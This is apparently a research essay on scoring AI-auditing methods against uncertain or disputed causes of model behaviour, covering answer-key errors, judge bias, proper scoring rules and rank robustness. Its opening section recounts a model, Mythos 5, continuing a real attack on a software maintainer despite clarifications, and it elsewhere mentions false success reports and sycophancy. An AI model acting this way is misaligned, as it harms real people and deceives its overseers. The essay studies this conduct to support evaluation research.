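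Järviniemi and colleagues replayed the most serious run in a simulation. Long tasks overflow a model's memory, so the model periodically continues from a summary of its work so far. They took the summary from just before a key step of the attack and added as many as 16 clarifications, such as that the software maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They did 25 runs of Mythos 5 at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to 16. They also asked the model directly about the target.

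Mythos 5's attacks did not become rarer as it began to answer that the maintainer was real, as they should have if it attacked because it thought the maintainer was simulated. After about four clarifications, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. With all 16 clarifications, it still continued the attack in every run. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25 runs.

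This is strong evidence against the simple version of the belief explanation, in which correcting the model's view of its target would have been enough. That version could still be right if the clarifications stopped affecting the model's view before it acted. A model's answer to a question may not match the view it works from, and Järviniemi and colleagues found that as Mythos 5 went on with the task, it said more often that the maintainer was simulated. The replays also began after the model had chosen its plan, so they can't distinguish indifference from a tendency to continue with that plan.

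The two investigations are also not fully independent. AISI and Anthropic each did their own analysis but shared and discussed findings along the way, so an entry shouldn't count them as two separate pieces of evidence. They also have opposite interests, since Anthropic made the model and benefits from an explanation that blames the test setup, while AISI ran the test and benefits from one that blames the model. Even so, both have published conclusions that go against their own interests.

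### Grading each version

The next table grades the claims about Mythos 5 that an entry on the PyPI incident would have contained at four dates. The grades are judgments under the criteria proposed earlier, made with knowledge of the later tests.

| Version | Recorded cause | Main evidence | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, July 30 | The setup led the model to believe that real systems were simulated | The model's written reasoning | Very low |
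| 2, August 31 | The setup, motivated reasoning and recklessness | A preliminary investigation, with the main experiments unfinished | Very low |
| 3, September 9 | Biased reasoning and recklessness, with the setup providing the opportunity | Restarts with edited evidence; the same evidence judged out of context | Moderate for recklessness, low for biased reasoning |
| 4, October 23 | As in version 3 | AISI's replays, added to the above | Unchanged |

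The restart evidence starts at a grade of high but drops one level for indirectness, because the restarts began partway through a run and used simulated responses. The claim about biased reasoning drops a second level because the comparison between the copies and the original was uneven. AISI's replays are consistent with the claim about recklessness, but they come from another incident. They might reasonably raise the raters' probabilities without changing the grade.

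The July explanation's claim about the open connection would have kept a high grade throughout. Mythos 5 could not have reached PyPI without that connection, and in September Anthropic still believed that isolating the environments would have prevented the incidents. Only the claim about what the model believed, which rested on the weakest kind of evidence, had to be dropped. Grading the two claims separately in July would have shown readers which one was likely to change.

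### Rules for revising an entry

1. Keep every version public, with its date, and never overwrite one.
2. Give the reason for each change: a factual correction, new evidence, a new reading of old evidence, or a clearer wording. On September 10 Anthropic corrected how long the malicious package had been online and how many systems the research model had entered. Corrections like these belong in the log, but they don't alter the recorded cause or require a new answer key.
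3. Treat a developer's new explanation as a reason to review the entry. It changes the recorded cause only if the evidence behind it does.
4. After new evidence, grade every claim again and ask the raters for new probabilities. Split the entry if its claims no longer stand or fall together.
5. Schedule a review before the developer retires the model, while outsiders can still run the missing tests.

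Changing an entry's recorded cause also changes which methods look good. Suppose a benchmark revises three of its 20 entries. If method P matched all three old answers and method Q matches the new ones, P loses three matches and Q gains three.

| | First answer key | Second answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Method P | 12 of 20 | 9 of 20 |
| Method Q | 10 of 20 | 13 of 20 |

P leads by two under the first key, and Q leads by four under the second. But if P's developers published their score before the revision and Q's published theirs after it, readers would compare 12 with 13 and see a near tie. Each published score should therefore stay unchanged and be labeled with the version of the key used, with any new score listed beside it. Rescoring requires each method's full answers, so the benchmark also has to keep those.

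Rescoring an auditing method against a revised explanation is fair only if the method had no access to that explanation. Anthropic published both its September assessment and the transcript of the PyPI run, so a language model trained later may have been trained on them. If a method built on that model attributes the attack to biased reasoning and recklessness, it may be repeating Anthropic's conclusion. Readers can check for this by comparing the entry's dates with the model's training cutoff.

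## Scoring auditing methods against uncertain causes

Revising an answer key fixes only the errors someone has noticed. A key for natural behaviors will also contain unnoticed errors, which affect every method's score. The damage is fairly mild if these are unrelated to the methods' own mistakes, and severe if the methods make the same errors.

### How a faulty key changes a score

Suppose each entry has one recorded cause and a method names one cause. Let *a* be the probability that the method is right, *e* the probability that the key is wrong, and *c* the probability that they name the same wrong cause when both are wrong. The method earns a point if both are right, which has probability a(1 − e), or if both are wrong in the same way, which has probability (1 − a)ec. So

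observed score = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)ec.

In the illustrative table below, the key is wrong for 20% of entries, and a quarter of shared misses coincide.

| | True accuracy | Both right | Both wrong in the same way | Observed score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method R | 70% | 56% | 1.5% | 57.5% |
| Method S | 60% | 48% | 2% | 50% |

Both scores are too low, and even a perfect method would score only 80%. But R still ranks first. The errors multiply the gap between the methods by 1 − e − ec, which shrinks it from 10 points to 7.5, so a benchmark would need roughly twice as many entries to detect it as reliably.

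Even rare label errors matter when methods are accurate. Randall and Heisenberg (2026), in *A Novel Method to Evaluate Models on Unreliable, Noisy and Inconsistent Labels*, cite a finding by Lam and Stork that if 1% of test labels are wrong, a classifier with a true error rate of 6% appears to make 15% more errors than it does. The formula gives about the same result. With only two possible labels, two wrong answers must coincide, so c is 1 and the apparent error rate is 6.88%. Randall and Heisenberg also cite an estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong, on average, in ten popular image benchmarks. Nobody has a comparable figure for the causes assigned to model behavior, but the error rate is probably much higher.

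### When a method repeats the key's mistakes

Now suppose that method S is still right 60% of the time but shares the key's errors. Over 100 entries, it finds the true cause in 60 of the 80 whose recorded cause is correct and repeats the key's wrong answer in the other 20. It scores 80%, the same as a perfect method would, while R stays at 57.5%. This reverses the ranking of S and R, and adding more entries of the same kind would only make the wrong result look more certain.

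This could easily happen with explanations of model behavior. For example, an auditing method that relied on Mythos 5's written reasoning would have matched a key based on Anthropic's July 2026 explanation, which came from the same reasoning. A method can also share errors with the key if both depend on the same interpretability tool, or if the language model behind the method was trained on the published explanation.

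Planted behaviors provide a partial check because their recorded causes come from the training records. Errors in the answer key should make a method score lower on natural behaviors than on planted ones. If it scores higher, the natural cases may be easier, but the maintainers should check whether the method and the key used the same evidence. They can also look at entries whose recorded cause has since changed. A method that matched most of the discarded causes probably shares the key's errors.

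### Correcting for a known error rate

If the maintainers know e and c, they can solve the formula for the true accuracy:

a = (observed score − ec) / (1 − e − ec).

For R this gives (0.575 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 70%, which is right. For the version of S that copies the key's errors, it gives (0.80 − 0.05) / 0.75 = 100%. The correction assumes that a method's errors are independent of the key's, so here it raises a score that was already too high.

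When the errors are independent and the rates are the same for every method, the correction rescales all the scores without changing their order, so it is of little use for ranking methods on a single key. It helps when a developer wants to know whether a method meets a fixed standard, such as 65% accuracy, or when people compare scores from two keys with different error rates.

Maintainers could estimate e by investigating randomly chosen entries much more thoroughly, for instance by retraining the models. The choice has to be random because people most want to recheck the doubtful entries. If maintainers recheck 30 entries and find six errors, the estimated error rate is 20%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 8% to 39%. R's corrected accuracy could then be anywhere from 62% to 93%, before allowing for chance in R's own score.

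A single error rate also ignores differences in difficulty. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) simulates dermatologists' mistakes following Dawid and Skene, with fixed error rates for each diagnosis, but acknowledges that real images with the same diagnosis vary in how ambiguous they are. Entries in an auditing benchmark vary too, and both the answer key and the method are likely to be wrong on the hard ones.

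Suppose that half the entries are easy, and that on these the key is wrong 5% of the time and R is right 90% of the time. On the hard half, the key is wrong 35% of the time and R is right 50% of the time. The averages are still 20% and 70%, but R's observed score rises to about 61% and its corrected accuracy to 75%, which is five points too high. Estimating a separate error rate for each evidence grade would reduce this problem, but few benchmarks will have enough entries to do it well.

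### Errors made by the judge

The formula also assumes that someone can tell whether a method's answer matches the key. Auditing methods usually report their findings in free text, and a language model decides whether they match. In AuditBench, Sheshadri and colleagues used Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the judge. It reads the investigator's guesses together, returns a single yes or no, and is instructed not to accept vague descriptions.

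Near misses are common even when the judge only has to recognize a behavior. One AuditBench model becomes much peppier as a conversation goes on. Some investigators saw summaries describing its rising enthusiasm but called it sycophancy, so they missed the planted behavior. Causes are harder to match because a statement like "It tells users what they hope to hear" might mean that Model M seeks approval or might only describe what it does.

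If the judge misses a share *m* of true matches and wrongly accepts a share *f* of the rest, a method that matches the key with probability *s* will receive

reported score = s(1 − m) + (1 − s)f.

With illustrative rates of 10% for m and 5% for f, R's score falls from 57.5% to 53.9%. The score for the original version of S, whose errors are independent of the key's, falls from 50% to 47.5%. The gap between the two scores is now 6.4 points, while the true gap is 10.

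Errors are worse when they affect one method more than the other. Suppose the judge never accepts a wrong answer but misses 5% of S's matches and 20% of R's, because R writes long, hedged explanations. R then scores 46% and S scores 47.5%.

*Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) gives an example of uneven scoring. It compared a language-model judge with a simple program that looks for the letter of the chosen answer. Across three models, the two disagreed on 229 answers, all from gpt-5-nano, which replied in free prose to 10% of the questions. The disagreements arose mostly because the program couldn't parse prose, but they show that scoring errors can fall entirely on one model.

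A model used as a judge may also be one of the models being scored. *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested twelve models on Indian financial regulation and used one of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, as the first judge. A small Microsoft model, added as a second judge, agreed with it on 79.9% of 874 answers. The researchers treated neither judge as correct and had people adjudicate. Newer judges probably do better, but even a much lower rate of disagreement could exceed the difference in scores between two auditing methods.

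Allowing many guesses gives the judge more chances to accept a wrong one. AuditBench's instructions encourage investigators to finish with close to the limit of ten guesses. If a judge assessed ten wrong guesses separately and accepted each with a probability of 5%, it would accept at least one about 40% of the time. When the guesses are about causes, ten could also simply cover every listed explanation, since an entry such as the one for o3 has only five.

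A benchmark can avoid much of this by collecting answers in two stages. The method first produces an open-ended explanation of the behavior, which shows whether it can find the cause without help. It then receives the candidate explanations and assigns a probability to each, including "none of these". Only the first stage needs a judge. People who don't know which method produced each answer should check a random sample of the judge's decisions, with enough from every method to show whether the judge makes more errors on some methods than on others.

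### Brier and log scores

Probabilities need a scoring rule that rewards honesty. Under a proper scoring rule, a forecaster expects to do best by reporting its true probabilities. The Brier score is one such rule. It adds up the squared differences between the reported probabilities and the outcome:

Brier loss = Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²,

where pᵢ is the probability given to explanation i, and oᵢ is 1 for the true cause and 0 for the others. The loss ranges from 0 for certainty in the right answer to 2 for certainty in a wrong one.

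The log rule looks only at the probability given to the true cause:

log loss = −ln p(true cause).

When the true cause is unknown, a benchmark can average the loss over its soft label. Suppose the soft label gives three explanations probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. A method that gives the first explanation a probability of 1 has a 60% chance of a loss of 0 and a 40% chance of a loss of 2, so its expected Brier loss is 0.80. Reporting the soft label itself gives an expected loss of 1 − (0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1²) = 0.54, which is the lowest possible.

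| Method's report | Expected Brier loss | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 | 0.54 | 0.90 |
| One third each | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| Certain of the first | 0.80 | Infinite |
| Certain of the second | 1.40 | Infinite |

A single-answer key would reverse the order of the first and third rows. If it recorded the first explanation as certain, the overconfident report would lose nothing and the more cautious one would lose 0.26. *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations* (2025) warns of the same effect in medicine, where reducing several experts' opinions to one label favors models that match the label over models that report realistic uncertainty.

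The infinite losses are a problem when the key may be wrong, because one faulty entry could ruin a good method's total. Madani (2024), in *Tracking Changing Probabilities via Dynamic Learners*, had a similar problem scoring predictions of data streams that contain unpredictable rare items. Madani generally prefers log loss to squared loss but caps it, and shows when the capped version is still approximately proper. With a floor of 1% on every probability, certainty in the first explanation would give a loss of about 1.84, and certainty in the second about 3.22. The Brier score is probably the safer choice for an auditing benchmark, since the loss on any single entry is at most 2.

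### The penalty for knowing more than the panel

Suppose the second explanation is true, and a method has found decisive evidence for it that the experts missed. If the method reports certainty, it loses 1.40 when scored against the experts' probabilities, while a method that copied those probabilities loses 0.54. Scored against the true cause, the first method would lose nothing and the second would lose 0.86.

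The problem persists when losses are averaged over many entries. Suppose many entries have the same soft label and the experts are perfectly calibrated, so the first explanation is true in 60% of them, the second in 30% and the third in 10%. A method that always identified the true cause with certainty would have losses of 0.80, 1.40 and 1.80 in the three kinds of entry, or 1.08 on average. That is twice the loss of copying the panel, and also worse than giving every explanation one third. Whenever the soft labels are calibrated and the experts are uncertain, a perfect method has exactly twice the average Brier loss of one that copies the panel.

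A scoring rule is proper only with respect to the outcome it uses. Here that outcome comes from the panel's opinions, so the best strategy is to predict the panel. This may do little harm while auditing methods are much worse than experts. But people build these methods largely to find causes that experts have missed, and scoring against a soft label penalizes a method that finds one.

One remedy is to treat scores against soft labels as provisional. If a later experiment establishes the cause, the maintainers can rescore the method's original answer against it. The method that was certain of the second explanation would then get credit if that explanation proved correct.

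Maintainers could also use each method to predict the results of experiments that haven't been run. The Model M entry, for example, lacks a test with users who hope to hear about a failure. Maintainers could use each method to estimate the probability that the false-report rate in that test will fall below, say, 8%. Once someone had run the test, they could use the Brier rule to score each forecast against the measured result instead of against opinions. A method might still predict the result for the wrong reason, and nobody can run some of the most useful tests, such as those on retired models. Even so, this is the best way to find out whether a method provides information the panel doesn't already have.

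### Skin diagnoses without a certain answer

Medical researchers have scored AI systems against uncertain labels for longer. *Evaluating AI systems under uncertain ground truth* (Stutz, Cemgil and colleagues, 2023) studied classifiers that choose among 419 skin conditions from photographs. For each case, several dermatologists had each given a ranked list of possible conditions. Earlier evaluations gave a condition one point for each first place, half a point for each second and a third of a point for each third, then treated the condition with the most points as the truth.

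Stutz and colleagues instead used statistical models to generate 1,000 sets of probabilities for the conditions, consistent with the dermatologists' lists. For each set, they checked whether the most probable condition was among a classifier's top three, and they averaged the results. They call this uncertainty-adjusted accuracy.

In one difficult case reviewed by six dermatologists, the leading diagnoses were melanoma, a dangerous cancer, and hemangioma, a usually harmless growth of blood vessels. A classifier that left melanoma out of its top three scored 0.70 under one statistical model and 0.52 under the other, while a classifier that listed both conditions scored 1.00 and 0.99.

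At least a quarter of the cases in the dataset had a seriously uncertain top diagnosis. A classifier's accuracy varied by up to 4 percentage points between the most and least favorable sets of probabilities, and the standard single-label method typically overestimated performance. When the classifiers had to match the whole set of the two or three most probable conditions, their scores fell sharply and their ranking changed.

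These results depend on how much the analyst trusts the dermatologists. Stutz and colleagues found no right level of trust and reported results for a range of levels. They also discussed some of the least certain cases with two dermatologists, who attributed most of the disagreement to missing information or inconclusive images and only a few cases to mistakes. *Conformal Prediction Under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (Stutz et al., 2023) shows how relying on a single label can give false assurance. Researchers tuned lists of possible skin conditions to contain the voted diagnosis 72% of the time, but the lists fell short of that target by 10% on average when checked against the experts' own annotations.

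An auditing benchmark could use the same approach by repeatedly drawing a cause for each entry from its soft label. If a method names one cause per entry, its average score on that entry is the probability the soft label gives to that cause. A method can still score higher by copying the panel than by finding the true cause. In the three-explanation example, always naming the experts' favorite scores 0.60 per entry, while always naming the true cause scores 0.6² + 0.3² + 0.1² = 0.46.

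### Other ways to handle doubtful entries

| Scoring option | How someone could game it | What it favors |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for plausible answers | Name the panel's likely favorite, or list many causes | Methods that reason like the panel |
| More weight for entries with higher evidence grades | Look only for causes that are cheap to test | Claims about prompts, and planted behaviors |
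| Credit for answering "unresolved" | Say it whenever a case looks difficult | Cautious methods |
| Dropping contested entries | Persuade an expert to dissent on an entry the method gets wrong | Methods that do well on easy cases |
| Merging similar explanations | Answer vaguely | Methods that can't separate close rivals |

Partial credit can greatly change a comparison. *Publicly Available Large Language Models for Trichoscopy* tested chatbots and 15 dermatologists on magnified images of the hair and scalp. The dermatologists were right 58.1% of the time and the chatbots 18.2%. When the researchers also counted alternative diagnoses, the figures rose to 68.3% and 44.4%, narrowing the gap from 40 percentage points to 24. The chatbots' alternative diagnoses may have been useful, or the chatbots may have gained by offering more guesses. If graders ask for probabilities that sum to 100%, each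 extra guess takes probability away from the others.

**Weighting by evidence grade** limits the effect of poorly supported entries on the total, but it also rewards methods for avoiding difficult questions. In the Model M entry, the prompt claim has a high grade, the training claim a low one and the disposition claim a very low one. If, for example, the four grades had weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the prompt claim would carry 57% of the entry's weight. A method that only deletes phrases from prompts could earn all of that 57% while revealing nothing about the training or the disposition.

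Weights based on expert agreement can also hide differences between methods. Kang and Mussmann compared two classifiers of toxic comments, with error rates of 5.3% and 4.7%. When they gave less weight to comments that people had disagreed on, both classifiers had a weighted error of 1.8%. The second classifier's advantage had apparently come mostly from ambiguous comments. That may not matter much for toxicity, but a better auditing method would be most valuable on the entries whose causes are disputed.

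Giving credit for "unresolved" rewards methods for admitting doubt, but a benchmark with 30 contested entries out of 100 would give 30 points to a method that always answered "unresolved". Maintainers could offer a smaller credit for this answer on every entry. If a correct answer earned 1 point and "unresolved" earned 0.3, a method should name a cause whenever it was more than 30% confident. On contested entries, the credit should also require the method to name the remaining candidate causes and a test that would distinguish them. Otherwise, a method could earn points just by recognizing the kind of case experts disagree on.

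**Dropping contested entries** is common in medicine. *An artificial intelligence model of whole-slide pathology specimens* asked six specialists to classify skin lesions and left the cases on which they split evenly out of one accuracy measure, because the true diagnosis was unclear. This is sensible when reporting a single number, but that number then measures accuracy only on the clearer cases.

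Other filters can make a test harder. *Benchmarking Off-the-Shelf Multimodal AI Models Against Dermatologists on Patient-Captured Skin Images* (2026) began with 318 cases and kept the 78 for which it could separate the three dermatologists' diagnoses. Those 78 had lower average confidence and less consensus than the 240 it excluded. Benchmark designers should therefore compare the entries they keep with the ones they drop instead of assuming which are easier.

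**Merging explanations** means accepting either of two causes that the evidence can't yet separate, such as approval-seeking and a habit of declaring success. Randall and Heisenberg tested a similar idea on flood maps whose labels were wrong under clouds and forests. They used precision, the share of predicted flooding that the label confirms, and compared three ways of handling bad labels.

| How they scored the prediction | Forest example | Cloud example |
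|---|---|---|
| Against a corrected map | 0.908 | 1.000 |
| Ignoring areas near the flood's edge | 0.945 | 0.979 |
| Soft labels near the edge | 0.760 | 0.618 |
| A coarser map | 0.938 | 0.981 |

Soft labels gave a perfect prediction a precision of only 0.618. Ignoring the doubtful areas came close to the right number in the forest example, but it discarded nearly all of the model's real error. The coarser map did best. However, the comparison used two constructed predictions, and the researchers set each method's parameters using the known size of the label errors, which a benchmark's maintainers won't have.

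Coarser categories don't always remove the doubt either. Stutz and colleagues grouped their 419 conditions into three levels of risk, and many cases were still uncertain. The two explanations for Model M call for different fixes, so merging them would also reward a method that couldn't identify which fix a developer needs.

### Reporting separate scores

No single total handles all these cases well, so a benchmark should report several. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, show what an overall average can hide. They scored three radiologists and several AI models on 500 chest X-rays against the majority label of five other radiologists. Their measure, F1, combines the share of reported findings that are right with the share of true findings that the reader caught.

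For medical devices visible in the X-ray, the three radiologists scored 0.98 when all five labelers had agreed, and GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 scored more than 22 points lower. When only three of the five had agreed, the radiologists scored 0.72, slightly below the models' scores of about 0.76. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting scores separately by level of agreement. They explain that an expert can match a 3-2 majority only about 60% of the time. But the majority could also be wrong in some of those cases, so a low score doesn't necessarily mean the reader was mistaken.

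An auditing benchmark should separate entries by evidence grade as well as by agreement, since experts can agree on a poorly tested cause. Its main score should be accuracy on entries with well-tested causes, including planted behaviors that have passed a behavioral check. It can report the Brier loss on contested entries separately, labeled as closeness to the panel so that readers don't mistake it for accuracy. A third score should cover forecasts of new experiments. It will be based on few results at first and become more useful as researchers run the missing tests.

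## Testing whether a ranking of methods survives doubt about the causes

A developer choosing between two auditing methods wants to know which is better, even if some of the recorded causes are in doubt. The benchmark's maintainers can rescore both methods under the different answer keys consistent with the evidence and check whether the same method always scores higher.

### Report a range of scores

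Suppose a benchmark has 40 entries, 25 with an established cause and 15 contested. Method T is right on 18 of the established entries. On 9 of the contested ones it names a live explanation, meaning one that the evidence hasn't ruled out. If all nine are wrong, T has 18 right answers out of 40, or 45%. If all nine are right, it has 27, or 67.5%. Method U is right on 16 established entries and names a live explanation on 12 contested ones, so its score lies between 40% and 70%. (These numbers are illustrative, as are those for T and U below.)

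Comparing the ends of these ranges suggests that T could be anywhere from 25 points behind U to 27.5 points ahead. But those extremes are possible only if the two methods never named the same explanation on a contested entry. Where they did, they are right or wrong together, and the entry can't change the gap between them. Maintainers therefore need to work out the difference entry by entry, for example:

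| Contested entries | Number | Effect on T's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Both name the same live explanation | 8 | None |
| They name different live explanations | 1 | −1 to +1 |
| Only U names a live explanation | 3 | −3 to 0 |
| Neither names a live explanation | 3 | None |

T leads by two on the established entries, so overall it is between two entries behind and three ahead, or −5 to +7.5 points. Only four entries leave the ranking unsettled, so those are the ones to investigate first. If T had led by five on the established entries, it would be ahead whatever the disputed causes turned out to be.

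The ends of the range may also be unlikely. Suppose one of the two explanations in the second row is true, with even odds, and each of U's three explanations in the third row has a 50% chance of being right. T then has a 50% chance of finishing ahead, a 25% chance of tying and a 25% chance of falling behind.

The range assumes that the true cause of each contested entry is among its live explanations. If the true cause might not be listed, a method that named an unlisted cause could also be right, and the range widens. The range also assumes that the 25 established causes are correct, so accounting for errors in them requires the separate formula for a faulty key.

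### Leave out one expert at a time

If the key depends on a panel's verdicts, one expert's opinion may decide the ranking. Maintainers can check this by rebuilding the key without each expert in turn and rescoring the methods.

The five raters of Model M gave approval-seeking final probabilities of 75%, 75%, 30%, 20% and 75%, for an average of 55%. Leaving out any one of A, B or E lowers the average to 50%, and neither explanation is the favorite. Leaving out C raises it to 61%, and leaving out D raises it to 64%. Experts who share an employer or relied on the same report should also be left out together, because removing only one leaves any error they share in the key. Without both A and B, the average is 42%, and the habit of declaring success becomes the favorite.

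In *CleanPatrick*, Gröger, Lionetti and colleagues (2025) ran this check on a benchmark for methods that find mistakes in image collections. One task is to find wrong diagnoses among 16,577 photographs of skin conditions. Crowd workers with medical knowledge judged whether each diagnosis was clearly wrong, and three dermatologists judged a sample of 400. The dermatologists often disagreed (Krippendorff's alpha was 0.42).

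The table gives four methods' AUROC scores, measured against the dermatologists' verdicts. AUROC is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen wrong diagnosis as more suspicious than a randomly chosen acceptable one, so guessing scores 50%.

| Experts in the key | Wrong diagnoses | SelfClean | Confident Learning | BHN | NoiseRank |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 33 | 55.8% | 55.2% | 51.0% | 43.7% |
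| Without expert 1 | 30 | 56.0% | 52.4% | 49.6% | 47.2% |
| Without expert 2 | 26 | 59.6% | 54.5% | 52.3% | 46.4% |
| Without expert 3 | 27 | 57.0% | 55.6% | 52.5% | 44.8% |

The order never changed, although SelfClean's lead over the second method varied from 0.6 to 5.1 points. This was a mild test, because removing an expert could only shorten the list of errors. With two experts left, a diagnosis counted as wrong only if both said it was, and any such diagnosis had already counted as wrong with all three.

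Replacing the dermatologists' labels with the crowd's made more difference. When the methods were scored against the crowd's labels for the whole collection, SelfClean still came first, but BHN came second with 56.0% and Confident Learning fell below chance, to 48.1%. Part of this change may come from the choice of images, since the 400 images were not a simple random sample.

### Resample experts and entries together

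The entries are also a sample. A different set of behaviors might have favored the other method, so a full check varies both the experts and the entries:

1. Draw a panel of the original size at random from the experts, allowing repeats.
2. Draw the original number of entries in the same way.
3. Build a key from the drawn experts' verdicts and record the difference between the two methods' scores.
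4. Repeat at least 1,000 times. The middle 95% of the differences is the interval.

With a few dozen entries, the confidence interval for the difference between two methods is wide even if the answer key is perfect. Suppose T and U differ on 10 of 40 entries, with T right on seven and U on three. T leads by 10 percentage points, but the 95% interval runs from about −5 to +25. With the same proportions, the benchmark would need more than 90 entries for the interval to exclude zero.

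Doubt about the experts weakens the result further. When five experts split 3–2, a redrawn panel reverses their verdict about 32% of the time. It reverses a 4–1 verdict about 6% of the time and never reverses a unanimous one. If the panel had split 3–2 on all ten entries where T and U differ, T's lead, averaged over the resamples, would shrink from 10 points to less than 4.

Gröger and colleagues did this with their three dermatologists and 400 images. SelfClean ranked first with an average of 56.2% (interval 43.5% to 67.2%), and NoiseRank ranked last with 44.8% (34.3% to 53.3%). The two intervals overlap, and SelfClean's includes 50%. Much of the width comes from having only about 30 wrong diagnoses to find. The panel was also so small that about one in nine redrawn panels consisted of the same dermatologist three times.

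Gröger and colleagues conclude that the ranking is robust. SelfClean still ranks first on average and NoiseRank last, but these intervals are too wide to confirm the order. Their overlap doesn't refute it either, because the methods are evaluated with the same images and experts, so the difference between two methods' scores may be more certain than either score. A benchmark should publish an interval for that difference, but the paper doesn't give one.

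Contested entries on their own are an even weaker basis for a ranking. Elangovan and colleagues model an expert's score as a series of biased coin tosses, with a standard error of

√(p(1 − p) / N),

where p is the chance of matching the majority and N is the number of items. On a 3–2 split between two explanations, p is about 60% for another expert and 50% for a random guesser. With 15 contested entries the standard error is about 13 points, which is larger than the gap between the expert and the guesser.

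The order of methods can also differ on disputed cases. In *CleanPatrick*, SelfClean stayed ahead on images with at least 10 votes. But on the roughly 180 images with at least 15 votes, SelfClean fell to 31.7% and BHN led with 57.4%. Those images had so many votes because people disagreed about them. *CleanPatrick* attributes the reversal to the small sample. That may be right, but an auditing benchmark would have even fewer contested entries.

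### Rankings that changed with the answer key

The 3.3% estimate of label errors cited earlier comes from *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021). Correcting the labels did not change the ranking of models on the two image sets that the paper examined closely. But larger models had learned to repeat some of the systematic errors. Under the corrected labels, a small model would overtake a larger one if the share of originally mislabeled images in the ImageNet test set rose by 6 percentage points.

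Disagreement among experts can also change how models rank, even when no label is plainly wrong. In *Clinical Uncertainty Impacts Machine Learning Evaluations*, Simone Lionetti and colleagues scored models on medical images twice, first using a single label per image and then using the share of experts who reported a finding. In the second score, an image with six votes out of ten counted as 0.6 of a positive case and 0.4 of a negative one.

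Among ten publicly ranked models for detecting an enlarged heart on X-rays, the model ranked first on one score fell to sixth on a second score, and the model ranked fourth rose to first. But the models were nearly tied on both scores, with AUROCs from 92.9% to 94.7% on the first and from 82.2% to 83.6% on the second, so the new order may be no more reliable than the old one.

The researchers also redrew the experts' votes 1,000 times to see how often the rankings changed. The second kind of scoring gave significantly more stable rankings in eight of nine tasks with average precision, another measure of ranking quality, and in three with AUROC. A stable ranking can still be wrong if the experts share a mistake. For causes, maintainers should use the panel's stated probabilities in this calculation instead of shares of votes.

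*Same Output, Different Gold* (Kulshreshtha, Dalmia and Mukherji, 2026) isolated the effect of the answer key by holding the answers fixed. It used a six-language benchmark for finding personal information in text, such as names and phone numbers. Two annotators had each marked nearly all of the 24,939 texts, and expert reviewers had independently marked about a tenth of them again. The researchers treated each annotator's work as the output of a competing system and scored it on 2,628 texts against both the benchmark's official key and the reviewers' key. The scores are F1 scores on a scale of 0 to 100.

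| | Annotator A | Annotator B | A's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official key | 91.62 | 88.79 | 2.83 |
| Reviewers' key | 86.67 | 86.79 | −0.12 |
| Change | 4.95 | 2.00 | 2.95 |

A's lead disappeared. The 95% confidence interval for the change in the lead runs from 1.97 to 3.87 points, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Kulshreshtha and colleagues rightly test this change directly, because finding that A's lead is statistically significant under one key and not under the other doesn't by itself show that the lead changed.

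The cause was an undocumented software default. When the annotators disagreed and nobody adjudicated, the software kept A's version 98.7% of the time, so the official key was partly a copy of A's answers. When the researchers looked only at texts where the key copied neither annotator, A's lead was −0.09 points. But there were only 135 such texts, and the interval of −4.5 to +4.5 was too wide to show whether any effect remained.

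The study's procedure applies to auditing methods, though its numbers may not, because it covers only human annotators and a single benchmark. For the AISI incident, maintainers could score each method against AISI's explanation and then against Anthropic's, and report how much the gap between methods changes. They can also count how often the recorded causes match each expert's or developer's original answers. If the recorded causes match one source much more often than the others, methods whose reasoning resembles that source's have an advantage.

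### Scoring predictions instead of explanations

Maintainers can avoid disputed causes by asking whether an explanation helps to predict what the model will do in a new situation. This property is known as counterfactual simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) describes a test with two phases. A predictor first sees a question x, the model's answer y and a changed question x′, and predicts the model's answer to x′. It then predicts again with the help of an explanation e:

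first prediction = P(x, y, x′)

second prediction = P(x, y, e, x′).

Researchers ask the model the changed question and compare both predictions with its actual answer. The explanation is useful if it improves the prediction.

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and its fellowship program applied this idea to thousands of natural behaviors. *Would this change your answer?* describes their system, CHIVE (Counterfactual Hypothesis Investigation Via Edits), which has four steps:

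1. **Sample.** The model under study answers each prompt 30 times. Most of the prompts come from real conversations with chatbots.
2. **Screen.** Another model looks for an unexpected behavior that appears in at least 30% of the answers and writes a yes-or-no question for detecting it. The question then stays fixed.
3. **Investigate.** An AI agent runs 5 to 15 experiments. In each one it edits the prompt, samples new answers and measures how often the behavior occurs.
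4. **Verify.** A judge model rates how well the experiments support the agent's explanation.

In one case, Google's Gemma 3 27B gave the wrong output range for a short function. The function, randomNum(max, min), picks a random whole number from zero up to but not including "max", then adds "min". With inputs of 10 and 2, it returns numbers from 2 to 11, but Gemma's answer was 2 to 9. Gemma made this kind of mistake in 26 of 30 answers, but in only 1 of 30 when the agent renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Removing the surrounding code made little difference. The agent concluded that the names had caused the mistake.

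The researchers score only predictions about the experiments and don't treat such explanations as the truth, because many are probably incomplete or partly wrong. Each test item states that a particular edit would change the rate of a behavior by at least 30 percentage points. The item counts as true if the measured change was at least 50 points and false if it was at most 15, and the researchers discard items in between. With 30 answers per condition, the standard error of the change is at most about 13 points, so sampling noise should rarely turn a false item into a true one. The false items are also plausible, since they come from edits the agent thought worth trying.

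Running the investigating model costs about $1 to $2 per investigation, so a benchmark could include thousands of investigations. No expert has to decide why the behavior occurred.

### Interpretability tools gave no advantage

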